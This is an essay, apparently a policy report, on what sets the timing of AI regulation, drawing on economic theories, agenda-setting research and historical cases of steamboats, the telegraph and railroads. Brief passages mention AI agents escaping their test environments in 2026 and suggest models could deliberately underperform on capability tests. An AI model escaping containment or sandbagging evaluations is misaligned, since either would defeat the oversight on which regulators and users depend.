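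An inspector can fine a careless company before an accident happens. If he catches nine in ten such companies, a $140 million fine has an expected cost of $126 million, which is more than the precautions cost. A company he catches would also rather pay the fine than spend $150 million fighting him. A moderate but likely fine can therefore persuade companies to take precautions when the threat of huge but rare damages does not.

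On this theory, regulation should follow the growth of companies. An incomplete survey in 1832 found only 106 American manufacturers with assets above $100,000, while by 1917 there were 278 firms with more than $20 million. Earlier economic theories implied that larger cases and richer defendants would make lawsuits more useful and regulation less so. The theory also challenges Stigler's, because Glaeser and Shleifer argue that the public and populist politicians pushed for these reforms and that industry fought them.

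But the dates fit only loosely. Glaeser and Shleifer admit that companies had grown large enough to justify regulation several years, and possibly decades, before the reforms. Their theory of need explains why inspectors had become more useful than lawsuits, but they turn to politics to explain the delay. By the 1890s many more voters worked for railroads and corporations, or lived in badly run cities. The quarrel between North and South no longer dominated elections as it once had. Popular magazines were exposing corporate abuses, and Theodore Roosevelt later campaigned on the issue.

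On this theory, frontier AI could be a hard case for courts because the possible damages are very large and the leading developers can afford to fight. They can hire expensive lawyers and draw out cases, though few people would suggest that they bribe judges. If the companies become powerful enough, regulators have no advantage over courts under the theory. This is close to Callander's warning that an industry can outgrow a government's power to control it.

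Demand for regulation can rise when courts are too weak to restrain companies, but also when courts are so strong that companies fear lawsuits. Late in the twentieth century, according to Glaeser and Shleifer, American juries awarded such large damages that some companies asked for regulation as protection. Using the theory to predict when AI rules will arrive therefore requires knowing which condition applies.

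### The cost of setting up a rule

Even a useful rule may not be worth its cost if it applies to too few people. Somebody has to draft it, win support for it and staff an office to enforce it, and much of this costs the same in a small state as in a large one. Mulligan and Shleifer (2005) build a theory of regulation on this fixed cost in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*.

In their model, a government introduces a rule for a type of dispute when

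n × (b − c) > F,

where n is the number of such disputes, b is the political value of having a rule for each one, c is the cost of applying it to each one, and F is the fixed cost. If the fixed cost is $10 million a year and b exceeds c by $500, the rule becomes worthwhile at 20,000 disputes a year. A growing state will reach that number at some point, and a state with twice as many people will usually reach it earlier.

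To test the idea, Mulligan and Shleifer measured the text of the laws of 37 American states in kilobytes, each equal to roughly a page. The estimated elasticity of the amount of law with respect to population was 0.31, so a state with twice the population had about 24% more law. Among the 17 larger states, the elasticity was 0.46. Neither income per head nor population in 1920 made a clear difference after they accounted for current population. Illinois had twice as many people as Indiana and 40% more law, including separate acts on coin slugs and installing peepholes.

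The volume of law is a crude measure, but their evidence on dates supports the same conclusion. Using Stigler's data on occupational licensing, they found that the ten largest states licensed occupations about five years earlier than the ten smallest. More populous states also tended to regulate the telegraph and women's working hours earlier. For workers' compensation, they argue that the number of people facing the danger matters more than total population. Wyoming, for example, ranked 47th of 48 states by population in 1910 but 29th by number of miners. States with more miners tended to pass compensation laws earlier, though the relationship was weak.

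Small states can act before they grow as large as the first states to act, because copying an existing law saves money. A government can also save money by using institutions it already has. Mulligan and Shleifer argue that France could introduce conscription more cheaply because the Revolution had already placed administrators in every part of the country. Similarly, a new AI law should cost less for a government with an experienced technology regulator than for a government that must first create an agency. California, New York and Illinois all have large populations, and New York ended up with California's compute and revenue thresholds. Both facts fit the theory, although three states are too few to test it.

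This evidence supports the functional-need account less than it first seems to. In Mulligan and Shleifer's model, a rule's value is its political value, which they distinguish from its value to society. People who don't vote or can't make themselves heard may add little to that political value even if they badly need the rule, while a well-organised industry that wants protection from competitors may add a lot. The fixed cost would delay a rule that serves the public in the same way as one that serves a few companies, so Stigler could have accepted most of these results.

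### Whether it pays to wait

When a technology is young, a government can easily change its course through regulation but has to guess at its effects. By the time the harm is obvious, companies, customers and other technologies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

Acemoglu and Lensman model a version of this problem. A new technology can spread through every industry and improves faster than the old one, but it may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries that adopted the technology won't be able to switch back. The economists suggest schools as an example, since they may be unable to remove chatbots even after evidence that chatbots harm learning.

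People in the model become more confident as time passes without a disaster. Suppose they start with a 20% belief that the technology will prove disastrous, and that a disaster, if one is coming, has about a 10% chance of arriving in any year. After ten quiet years their belief falls to about 8%. An industry should adopt the technology once

gain today > μ × λ × η × L,

where μ is the current belief that a disaster will come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back, and L is the resulting loss. As μ falls, more industries pass the test. Adoption should usually be slow at first and speed up later.

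Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly if a disaster would do great damage. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so rapid improvement raises the stakes. Rapid improvement also makes future output more valuable relative to today's, so a short delay sacrifices little. A government could achieve the best path of adoption with a separate tax for each industry. If it can't set such taxes, it can still help by banning the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

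This result depends on people learning about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines what happens if people can learn only by using the technology. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first of two periods equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted, so society learns nothing in that period if it adopts none.

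Suppose a technology brings $1 billion of benefits per period but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does $3 billion of damage per period. Using it for one period loses $0.2 billion on average. But full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and if it is, society stops using it. There is a 60% chance that it is safe and brings another $1 billion in the second period. Ignoring discounting, the two periods together gain $0.4 billion on average, so society should adopt the technology immediately.

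If society can't stop using the technology, the same decision loses $0.4 billion on average, because a harmful technology keeps doing damage in the second period. Gans therefore favours faster adoption when people can learn about the technology only by using it, and most strongly when they can reverse adoption. When they can't, there is more reason for caution, though limited early use may still be worth the risk because people learn from it.

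Frontier AI doesn't fully fit either model. When AI agents escaped from their test environments in 2026, the developers were learning from tests, but outsiders still suffered the consequences. Releases also differ in how reversible they are. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that the public has downloaded.

Liability also lets governments wait before restricting a technology, because companies know they will have to pay for any harm they cause. The abstract of *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* reports that, in a model of two competing technologies, liability and other measures that apply after the fact do better than advance restrictions in most scenarios. Which approach does better depends on how large the possible harm is relative to the benefits. It would also depend on whether courts can make companies pay, which Glaeser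 and Shleifer doubt in the case of very large firms.

These models show when an imaginary planner should introduce rules. The planner wants the best outcome for society and never has to win an election. Real governments often act differently. Acemoglu and Lensman would restrict the most dangerous uses first and relax the restrictions later, but in 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses and started to enforce those on model developers. Wise or not, that choice can't be explained by an optimal-timing model unless the model's reasoning influenced the people who made it.

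### A need doesn't pass a law

Philosophers of social science have a standard objection to explaining a law by society's need for it. The law's benefits come after it passes, so they can't have caused it to pass. Somebody had to propose the bill, find the votes and overcome the people who preferred delay. The explanation has to include a mechanism that connects society's need to those actions.

One possible mechanism is that officials expect a harm, see that a rule would prevent it and act before it happens. This can explain a rule's timing only if officials agree about the danger or find experts they trust. Hadfield points out that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award for work in the same field, yet Bengio and Hinton want governments to act immediately against existential risks from AI, while LeCun thinks such fears are ridiculous. Officials could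 therefore find a famous scientist to support them whether or not they wanted a law.

Governments can also learn from each other, since a state with a useful rule might prosper and others might copy it. This could work well for occupational licensing or workers' compensation, where dozens of states had decades to compare results. The first duties on frontier developers are too recent for such a comparison, so governments that copy them do so before anyone has shown that they work.

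Victims and their supporters can also press for a law, which is how Glaeser and Shleifer eventually explain the American reforms. This pressure is weakest when each person faces only a small loss or risk, because few will organise. An accident or scandal can make such people easier to mobilise, but then the timing of the law depends on when it happens as well as on the size of the problem.

People sometimes agree that a rule is needed but doubt that it would work. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts that public concern is warranted but sees three obstacles to restricting the development of advanced AI. Inspectors can't detect AI development the way they can detect uranium enrichment. Countries won't accept limits that might weaken them against rivals. And doctors, farmers and software developers who benefit from AI will resist restrictions, so no government could maintain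 them for long.

Koonin, a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, overstates the first obstacle when he writes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account. That may be true of small models, but few companies can afford to train a frontier model. His argument also applies mainly to controlling development worldwide. He accepts that a country can make its own developers more transparent and accountable, so his obstacles explain the lack of a strict global regime better than they explain a delay in passing a national disclosure law.

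The functional-need account can start to resemble its rivals once someone explains how a need leads to a rule. The two developers who lobby for compulsory testing are pursuing their interests, and voters who demand a law after a disaster are responding to an event. The account adds something only if it predicts that a worse unsolved problem brings an earlier rule even when lobbying and public attention are about the same. A researcher would also have to measure the problem before the law passed. Otherwise, any timing would fit the account, because the researcher could infer from a new law that society needed it and from a delay that society didn't need it yet.

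Long inaction after clear harm would count against the account if courts and the industry had also failed to deal with the harm and a workable rule was available. By this standard, the decades-long delay in regulating American corporations is awkward for Glaeser and Shleifer, although they can explain it by bringing in politics. Large differences in timing between places with similar problems would also count against the account. People in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington use many of the same frontier models, so their need for a rule can't differ as much as the dates do, unless older laws or institutions already protect some of them better.

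The end of the US federal reporting duty in January 2025 is also hard to explain by society's needs. When a new president revoked it, the models had not changed that day, and officials had no new way to find out what the companies knew. California created a related duty eight months later, which is hard to explain if the federal one had never been necessary.

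## How do accidents, public attention and elections affect the date?

Companies' interests and society's needs usually change slowly. An accident, a burst of public attention or an election may determine the day a legislature passes a law, even when the interest or need behind the law is years old.

### Why a law needs three things at once

The political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known theory of this kind in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), building on the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises that model as one in which problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably. For example, someone may favour a solution for years before finding a problem to attach it to.

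Kingdon described three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix, perhaps because of an accident or a worrying statistic. In the solution stream, officials, academics and lobbyists develop proposals and drop those that look unworkable, too expensive or at odds with prevailing values. In the politics stream, the public mood, interest groups and changes of government affect how receptive the people in power are. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, calls the streams partially independent because each can change while the others stay the same.

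Legislators alarmed about a problem but without a workable bill can only hold hearings. A good bill rarely gets time in a crowded session if nobody sees a problem, and it fails if the people in office oppose it. Kingdon called the moment when all three streams can come together a policy window, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as often fleeting. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close unused because attention tends to move to another problem before anyone has worked out a solution to the first. A solution therefore often has to exist before the window opens.

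Suppose that in any month there is a one-in-five chance that voters are worried about AI, a one-in-two chance that a workable bill is ready, and a one-in-four chance that the majority is receptive. If these conditions are independent, all three hold in one month in 40. If somebody always keeps a bill ready, this rises to one month in 20. Advocates can therefore get a law passed sooner without making anyone more worried. In practice the conditions are not independent, since an accident can change the public mood and prompt new proposals.

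EU negotiators could respond to ChatGPT by adding a chapter to the AI Act, which was already a bill. A legislature without a bill would have had to draft and negotiate a whole law, which took the EU more than three years.

Kingdon also gave an important role to "policy entrepreneurs", people who spend time and money joining the streams. A developer that wants one federal law could play this role, and so could a scientist who fears a catastrophe. The theory is therefore compatible with both the elite-interest and functional-need accounts, and adds the conditions under which either kind of advocate succeeds.

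Like the other two accounts, the theory is easy to fit to any law after it passes, so a fair test would judge the three streams in advance and include the months when nothing happened. The theory also usually predicts only when an issue will reach the agenda, and many issues stay there for years.

### Why some accidents fade

A focusing event is a sudden, visible accident or scandal that moves an issue up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines the term more strictly. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group. The public and officials must also learn of it at about the same time, which gives the responsible industry little chance to prepare its response.

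Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect depended heavily on who was ready to use it. Hurricanes did enormous damage, but few organised groups pressed Congress for better prevention afterwards. Earthquakes had a more active community of scientists and engineers. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, environmental groups were well organised and Congress had been arguing over oil spill bills for more than a decade. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The accident explains the law's date much better than its content, most of which legislators had already debated.

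Public attention to an accident is therefore likely to fade if no organised group takes up the issue, if nobody has a bill ready, or if another crisis replaces it in the news. Many harms from AI also attract less attention because they don't look like a single event. For example, a biased hiring system may reject thousands of people who never find out why.

Schiff studied 63 documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, while 40 mentioned events such as technical advances or moves by rival countries. Events of the second kind made up nearly 96% of all the events mentioned. The press had widely reported wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and crashes involving self-driving cars, but the documents hardly mentioned them.

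Schiff coded the documents alone and used a broader definition of a focusing event than Birkland's. Most of the documents came from executive agencies, which may be less inclined than legislators to discuss scandals. The results suggest that publicity alone didn't get these harms into federal strategy, but they can't show that legislators ignored the harms. The escapes of AI agents from their test environments in 2026 come closer to Birkland's definition than most earlier AI harms did.

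### Business power when nobody is watching

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why the same companies can win for years and then lose. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Few voters follow takeovers, and organised managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in government. They could lobby, sit on the informal committees that wrote the rules, and rely on politicians and journalists to defer to their expertise. Managers had less success over executive pay, an issue that angered voters.

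Suppose a legislator represents 100,000 voters, most of whom favour an AI safety bill. If she opposes it, campaign money from developers who also oppose it will gain her 1,000 votes, but 5% of the voters who find out how she voted will turn against her. She loses only 100 votes if 2% of voters find out, but 3,000 if 60% do. Supporting the bill would win her more votes once more than 20% of voters are paying attention.

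The developers' interests, their money and the bill stay the same whether public attention is low or high. A researcher who studied only the period of low attention would conclude that companies decide when laws pass, while one who studied only the period of high attention would conclude that voters do. Greater public attention could also explain why Congress was able to impose a new regulator on the wealthy financial industry after its scandals.

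AI policy probably attracted little public attention for most of the 2010s. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, uses the political scientist William Gormley's term "board room politics" for complex subjects that attract little public interest and that officials and industry tend to settle between themselves. Developers could therefore have delayed rules before 2022 and lost some of that ability afterwards, even if they had just as much money.

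But public attention doesn't guarantee a law. If voters lose interest before officials write the detailed rules, companies can regain much of what they lost in the legislation. The parties may also take opposite sides once an issue becomes prominent. *How new issues become polarized* (Schiff, 2025) notes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, and uses a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies to examine how partisanship takes hold. In a legislature that needs votes from both parties, a prominent partisan issue can be harder to legislate on than one that gets little attention.

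### Elections

The clearest effect of an election on frontier AI rules so far came in January 2025, when the new president revoked a federal reporting duty. The election calendar explains that date better than any accident.

Elections also affect politicians who stay in office, because they worry about blame. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi reported that between 2018 and 2022 American states were less likely to adopt AI policies when inflation or unemployment rose. Parinandi thinks this is because lawmakers don't want the public to connect them with lost jobs or a worse economy. This is plausible, but those years include the pandemic, when unemployment jumped and legislatures had more urgent business. The period also ends just as ChatGPT appeared.

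Companies can use elections to discourage legislators from supporting a bill. By March 2026, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), AI super PACs were spending record amounts against state candidates who wanted tougher rules. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited money on a campaign as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidate. This spending can delay a law even if the targeted candidates win, because other legislators may withhold their support to avoid becoming targets. It could also backfire if it gets more voters interested in AI, so a super PAC has a reason to run advertisements about other issues.

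### Did attention bring AI rules forward?

AI regulation sped up when public interest in AI grew. An informal analysis, posted online by an independent researcher, combined a worldwide database of news stories, Google search data and a list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 that the researcher compiled by hand. The list averaged 0.15 events a month before ChatGPT's release and 1.00 a month afterwards.

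If the list covers the whole period, those rates imply only about 14 events in the eight years before ChatGPT and 37 in the three years after it, so a few doubtful entries could change the ratio noticeably. The list also included regulatory events of any kind, so the rise doesn't measure the increase in binding rules on frontier developers.

Surprisingly, regulation increased at the same time as the most favourable sustained news coverage of AI in the data, along with the largest rise in searches. Once the analysis controlled for search interest, the volume of news coverage didn't help predict regulation. More searching tended to come before more positive coverage, but positive coverage didn't predict more searching. Legislators may therefore respond to public attention to a technology even when much of it is enthusiastic. That would distinguish AI from industries where laws followed disasters,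 as the American drug law of 1938 did.

None of this establishes that attention caused the rules. ChatGPT's release could have led the public to search for information about AI and officials to consider legal rules, without either group influencing the other. Some later events, including the EU's enactment of the AI Act, came from proposals that were already under way. The statistical results don't show whether attention led to regulation or whether laws, coverage and new AI capabilities were all rising together. ChatGPT's release was also a single event, so nobody can check whether the pattern repeats.

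Schiff's study of Congress has many more observations, though it covers an earlier period. He compared 4.9 million public messages about AI on Twitter between 2017 and 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. In weeks when public messages were one standard deviation higher, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more messages about AI, 22.4% more than usual. A similar rise in congressional messages was associated with only 2.4% more public ones. Public messages about AI's economic side were clearly linked to those from Congress, but public messages about ethics or competition with other countries were not.

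Schiff cautions against reading these figures as cause and effect, since an outside event could prompt both groups to post. People who use the hashtag "#AI" are also unlikely to be typical voters, and a member of Congress can post about AI without supporting a bill. State politicians also seem to respond to the public. *Bottom up?* analyzed more than 122 million Twitter messages on many subjects from 2018 and 2021, and found that state legislators followed both debates in Congress and the concerns of people in their own states. A burst of national interest could therefore produce bills in many states at once.

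The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in late 2021. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office a version of the email. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they emphasised ethics or technological competition.

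The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar. Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control group and stories by 34%, but the researchers judged the two equally effective. Ethical and economic arguments also did equally well. A later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), reports that legislators engaged more in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and resources.

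Because the emails were randomly assigned, they probably caused the difference. But a click doesn't show how a legislator would vote, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT. For this question, it mainly shows that a single person's story can interest legislators when somebody brings it to them. Federal agencies had largely left such stories out of their documents, which fits Birkland's view that an event needs an organised group behind it.

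### Attention that came before the harm

Public interest in AI surged in late 2022, before AI systems could do most of what safety advocates feared. Policy researcher Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that this early attention led advocates to seek rules for technologies that did not yet exist, such as models that could assist large cyberattacks or agents that could escape human control. Leicht thinks the risks are real but doubts that it was the right time to legislate against them.

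Leicht's reasons are mostly political. A law against future risks imposes paperwork immediately and makes nobody's life visibly better for years, so it is easy to oppose. People who give warnings that don't come true quickly also lose credibility. Leicht says this happened with AI-designed pathogens, when evidence suggested that the current risk was smaller than some officials believed. Opponents of California's SB 1047 also learned to work together while fighting it, which should make them quicker to organise against the next bill. He would have used the window to build government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which met less resistance and could advise legislators when the harms became clearer.

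An early law may also target the wrong thing. Leicht points out in *A Moving Target* that the EU had to adapt its rules twice, first to general-purpose models and then to models that became more capable by reasoning for longer.

Waiting for harm may mean waiting too long, an objection Leicht largely accepts. Job losses, accidents and economic growth show what a model can do only after people have used it widely, and a small technical improvement could make a harmless system dangerous. He concedes that his case for delay is weaker if risks jump suddenly instead of growing through a series of smaller accidents. The AI agents' escapes and Mythos's reported skill at finding software vulnerabilities, both within two years of his December 2024 article, support the objection more than his original argument. Rules drafted in 2023 for systems that didn't yet exist would have been in force when those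 systems arrived.

Legislators could try to avoid the choice by passing a law that takes effect only when AI reaches a specified level of ability. Leicht argues that developers could manipulate the tests, for instance by making a model perform badly on purpose, and that politicians would get little credit for a law that might do nothing for years. He thinks such laws suit issues that voters aren't watching, but by Culpepper's reasoning, those are the issues on which developers can most easily block them.

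## What do earlier dangerous technologies show?

Legislators have dealt with dangerous new technologies for almost two hundred years, so history provides more tests of the three accounts than frontier AI can. Whether laws come decades late, as people most often conclude from this history, depends on when one starts and stops counting.

### Counting the years

The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and Congress passed its first general law on aviation safety, the Air Commerce Act, in 1926, 23 years later. City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, puts the lag at 50 years because it counts to the 1958 law that created today's Federal Aviation Administration, though the exact figure is 55. The lag is eight years if counted to 1911, when Connecticut began to register aircraft and license pilots.

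Edison opened his first power station in 1882, and Congress created the Federal Power Commission 38 years later, in 1920. City Journal counts 50 years between the two events. The commission gained authority over electricity sales between states only in 1935, 53 years after the station opened.

The starting date matters just as much for AI. City Journal suggests starting from either a 1986 paper on machine learning by Geoffrey Hinton or the founding of the chip company Nvidia in 1993. The table shows how much such choices can change the result.

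| Technology | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Fulton's *Clermont*, 1807 | First federal safety law, 1838 | 31 years |
| Steamboats | Fulton's *Clermont*, 1807 | Central inspection service, 1871 | 64 years |
| Telegraph | Morse's demonstration, 1844 | First state laws, 1845 | 1 year |
| Telegraph | Morse's demonstration, 1844 | First duties on operators, 1847 | 3 years |
| Aviation | First flight, 1903 | Connecticut's law, 1911 | 8 years |
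| Aviation | First flight, 1903 | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 23 years |
| Aviation | First flight, 1903 | Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | 55 years |
| Frontier AI | Hinton's paper, 1986 | Signing of SB 53, September 2025 | 39 years |
| Frontier AI | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Signing of SB 53, September 2025 | 34 months |

Comparing AI's 34 months with aviation's 23 years exaggerates how much faster governments have become. The Wright brothers' aircraft was a prototype that few people saw, whereas ChatGPT was a product with millions of users. If the equivalent prototype was OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, the lag to SB 53 was about five years. SB 53 is also a state law, so its counterpart in aviation is Connecticut's law of 1911, passed eight years after the Wrights' first flight. On this comparison, AI's lag is still shorter, but by about three years instead of 20.

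The European Environment Agency measures the time from the first credible scientific warning of a harm to effective action. In many of its case studies, the gap was years or decades, and in a few it was more than a century. This measure is a reasonable way to judge whether governments ignored evidence, but it works badly for AI because people disagree about which warnings were credible. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might pursue goals their makers hadn't intended. Counting from then would give a lag of 65 years, though there was nothing to regulate for most of that time.

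An informal online survey, *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*, estimates lags of more than five years for high-frequency trading, more than six for self-driving cars and about 30 for computer hacking. People were tricking the phone network by the mid-1960s, and Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act about 20 years later, in the mid-1980s. The hacking figure also includes the several years prosecutors then took to make much use of the law.

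More importantly, the figure for high-frequency trading leaves out the role of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Congress had passed no law on the practice, but the SEC could already write rules for exchanges. On 6 May 2010 share prices suddenly collapsed in what became known as the flash crash. Five weeks later, on 10 June, the SEC published rules that made exchanges pause trading in certain shares if the price moved at least 10% within five minutes. The speed of this response supports Callander's advice to give an agency authority early, though the new rules covered only some shares and dealt with a symptom of fast trading rather than the trading itself.

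### When the first law helps the industry

The survey's timeline for self-driving cars runs from 2005, when several vehicles finished a race organised by the US military's research agency, to a 2011 Nevada law that Google had asked for. The law required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for testing the cars, which gave Google a clear legal basis for putting them on the road. A first law can therefore come early because it gives companies something they want.

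American states treated the telegraph in a similar way. Parinandi (2023), in *What Happens When the States Regulate First*, studied state telegraph laws from 1845 to 1860, using records that the economic historian Tomas Nonnenmacher had sorted into five types of rule. Two types helped telegraph companies by protecting their equipment and establishing where they could build lines. The other three restricted the companies by penalising operators who disclosed messages to outsiders, specifying which messages operators had to accept, and setting the order in which they had to send them.

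New Jersey and New York passed the first telegraph laws in 1845, and these only helped the companies. No state imposed a duty on operators until 1847. By 1860, 32 states had at least one of the five rules, and 25 of them had at least one that restricted operators. New Jersey passed its first law restricting operators ten years after its first law helping the companies.

Parinandi wanted to know why some states acted sooner. For each of five rules, he followed every state from the year of the first adoption by any state until it adopted the rule or the period ended. Pooling the rules gave him up to 996 observations. He then ran four versions of a logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a state changes the odds that it will adopt a rule in a given year.

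States became more likely to adopt a rule over time. Neither the share of seats held by Democrats nor the length of a state's railroads made a clear difference. States seemed to follow their neighbours in two of the four versions of the analysis, but not in the one that allowed for nationwide shocks in particular years. The number of public schools was the only characteristic of the states themselves that predicted adoption in all four. Parinandi argues that people who had accepted taxes for schools were readier to accept government action elsewhere. In the published article, Parinandi adds that states with more schools were also more likely to pass three unrelated reforms, including one that let married women own property.

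The evidence for this explanation is weak. Parinandi counted schools rather than schools per person, and he controlled for population density but not total population. New York and Ohio each had more than 10,000 schools partly because they had so many people. The result may therefore repeat Mulligan and Shleifer's finding that larger states regulate earlier. The estimated effect also varies widely, with an extra 1,000 schools raising the odds of adoption by about a fifth in the simplest version of his analysis and roughly sevenfold in the most demanding one.

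### Does it matter whether an invention looks new?

In 1987, a political scientist who compared American policies on dangerous inventions concluded that how soon governments regulate an invention depends on how familiar it seems. If people see it as a version of something they already know, governments quickly regulate it through existing laws and agencies. But governments tend to do nothing for years or decades about an invention that seems entirely new, and the eventual response is likely to come from the federal government.

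Early motor cars in Britain are an extreme example of the familiar type. An 1865 law limited steam-driven road vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead of them. Parliament passed it before the first motor cars existed, so the lag was negative, but it applied to them too until Parliament exempted lighter vehicles in 1896. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, counts these "red flag" laws among the rules that did unintended harm.

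Courts also treat new technologies as versions of old ones. *Technological Innovations and Endogenous Changes in U.S. Legal Institutions, 1790-1920* (Khan, 2004) calls this "adjudication by analogy" and finds that it reduced the cost of adapting the law to steamboats, railroads and the telegraph. Major inventions still eventually led to deeper changes, including more regulation by government agencies and a different division of work between the states and the federal government.

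An apparently opposite view is that governments treat new risks more harshly than old ones. The Cato Institute's *Exorcists versus Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* says that Congress usually sets standards for familiar dangers such as cars and coal, but requires new products such as aircraft and nuclear plants to pass a screening before anyone may use them. Both views can be right, because a new drug goes to an agency that already screens drugs, while an invention outside every existing category may have no agency to screen it.

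Frontier AI doesn't fit the 1987 pattern well. Many people regard it as entirely new, yet the first federal duty on developers came eleven months after ChatGPT, and states rather than Congress then passed the first American statutes. The theory could still hold if legislators saw AI as just another kind of software, but the evidence for that would have to come from newspapers and debates from before the laws.

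### Steamboats: three disasters and three laws

The historian Kevles (2025) dates the formal start of federal regulation of technology to 1838, when Congress passed a law on steamboat boilers. By then steamboats had been exploding, colliding and catching fire for decades. Owners competed on speed, and a captain who kept his boiler at a safe pressure lost passengers to one who didn't. The functional-need account predicts a rule in this situation, but on its own it can't explain why Congress acted in 1838 rather than 1828.

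Legislators started work on the Steamboat Act of 1838 four months before the explosion usually given as the reason for it. Brockman, who wrote a history of the steamboat laws, dates the initial bill to December 1837. The boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded on 25 April 1838, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed the act 73 days later. The explosion may have got the bill passed sooner.

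*Boiler Wrecks* explains that the law was too vague to achieve much. The law had federal judges appoint local inspectors to check that hulls were sound and boilers safe, but it didn't define "safe". People with a financial interest in building steamboats couldn't serve as inspectors, which ruled out many people who understood the boats. In July 1852, at least 70 people died when the *Henry Clay* was wrecked on the Hudson after racing another boat. It had been carrying about 500 passengers but only two lifeboats, and an inspector had probably approved this.

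Congress passed a stricter law 33 days after the wreck. It specified boiler materials, required pressure tests and made pilots and engineers pass an examination. Few legislatures could write such detailed standards in a month, so much of the text was probably drafted before the wreck. Local officials continued to handle enforcement. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board, most of them Union soldiers returning from prison camps. Over 1,700 died. In 1871, nearly six years later, Congress created a central inspection service with uniform standards and the power to limit passenger numbers.

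The *Sultana* was the deadliest of the three accidents but had the slowest response. It exploded less than two weeks after Lincoln's assassination, when newspapers were busy with other news. The *Henry Clay* killed far fewer people, but it sank close to New York City and many of the victims were rich and prominent. This contrast fits the idea of a focusing event, because who dies and what else is in the news can matter more than how many die. The *Sultana*'s crew and the army officers who loaded it had also ignored existing rules, so Congress had to reorganise enforcement rather than write more requirements.

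The functional-need account explains the content of the laws better than their dates. The 1852 law defined what the 1838 law had left vague, and the 1871 law centralised what the 1852 law had left to local officials. Although the 1838 law was binding, Congress took another 33 years to set up a system that lasted. If frontier AI follows the same course, today's disclosure laws may come many years before the rules that eventually matter.

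### Did the railroads want the 1887 law?

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railroads to charge reasonable rates and created a federal commission to oversee them. The law addressed prices rather than safety, and Congress waited until 1893 to require the automatic couplers and air brakes that made work on trains safer. Scholars still argue about the 1887 law because it is one of the best-known examples of an industry supposedly asking for its own regulation.

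The historian Gabriel Kolko made that claim in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965). The railroads had tried to keep rates up by forming pools, agreements to share traffic or revenue. Pools kept collapsing because members secretly cut their rates to win business, and the courts wouldn't enforce the agreements. Meanwhile, states were passing their own rate laws. According to Kolko, railroad executives turned to the federal government to end the price wars and escape the state laws.

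Kolko's critics point out that the Act banned pooling, although many railroads wanted Congress to make pools legal and enforceable. It also restricted charging more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same line, which railroads did to make up for low rates on competitive routes. Edward Purcell argued in *Ideas and Interests* (1967) that many kinds of businessmen, including merchants who shipped goods by rail, had pressed for federal control to protect themselves. If an executive supports a mild bill because he fears a harsh one, his support doesn't show that his industry wanted to be regulated.

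The more immediate reason for the date was the *Wabash* case, in which the Supreme Court ruled in October 1886 that states couldn't regulate rates on journeys that crossed state lines. That left nobody able to regulate a large part of the country's rail traffic, and the president signed the Act less than four months later. Yet the House and the Senate had passed competing bills earlier in 1886. The Court's decision pushed them to compromise, much as the *Moselle* explosion sped up a bill already before Congress.

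Kolko's argument is more convincing for the Elkins Act of 1903, which banned secret discounts to favoured customers. Big shippers had been pressuring the railroads into giving these discounts, and railroad managers helped write the ban. If Kolko is right, the railroads got a law they wanted, but sixteen years after the first railroad law. The elite-interest account may explain an industry's second or third law better than its first, because a regulated industry has had time to learn what it can get from a regulator.

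### The drug that killed a hundred people

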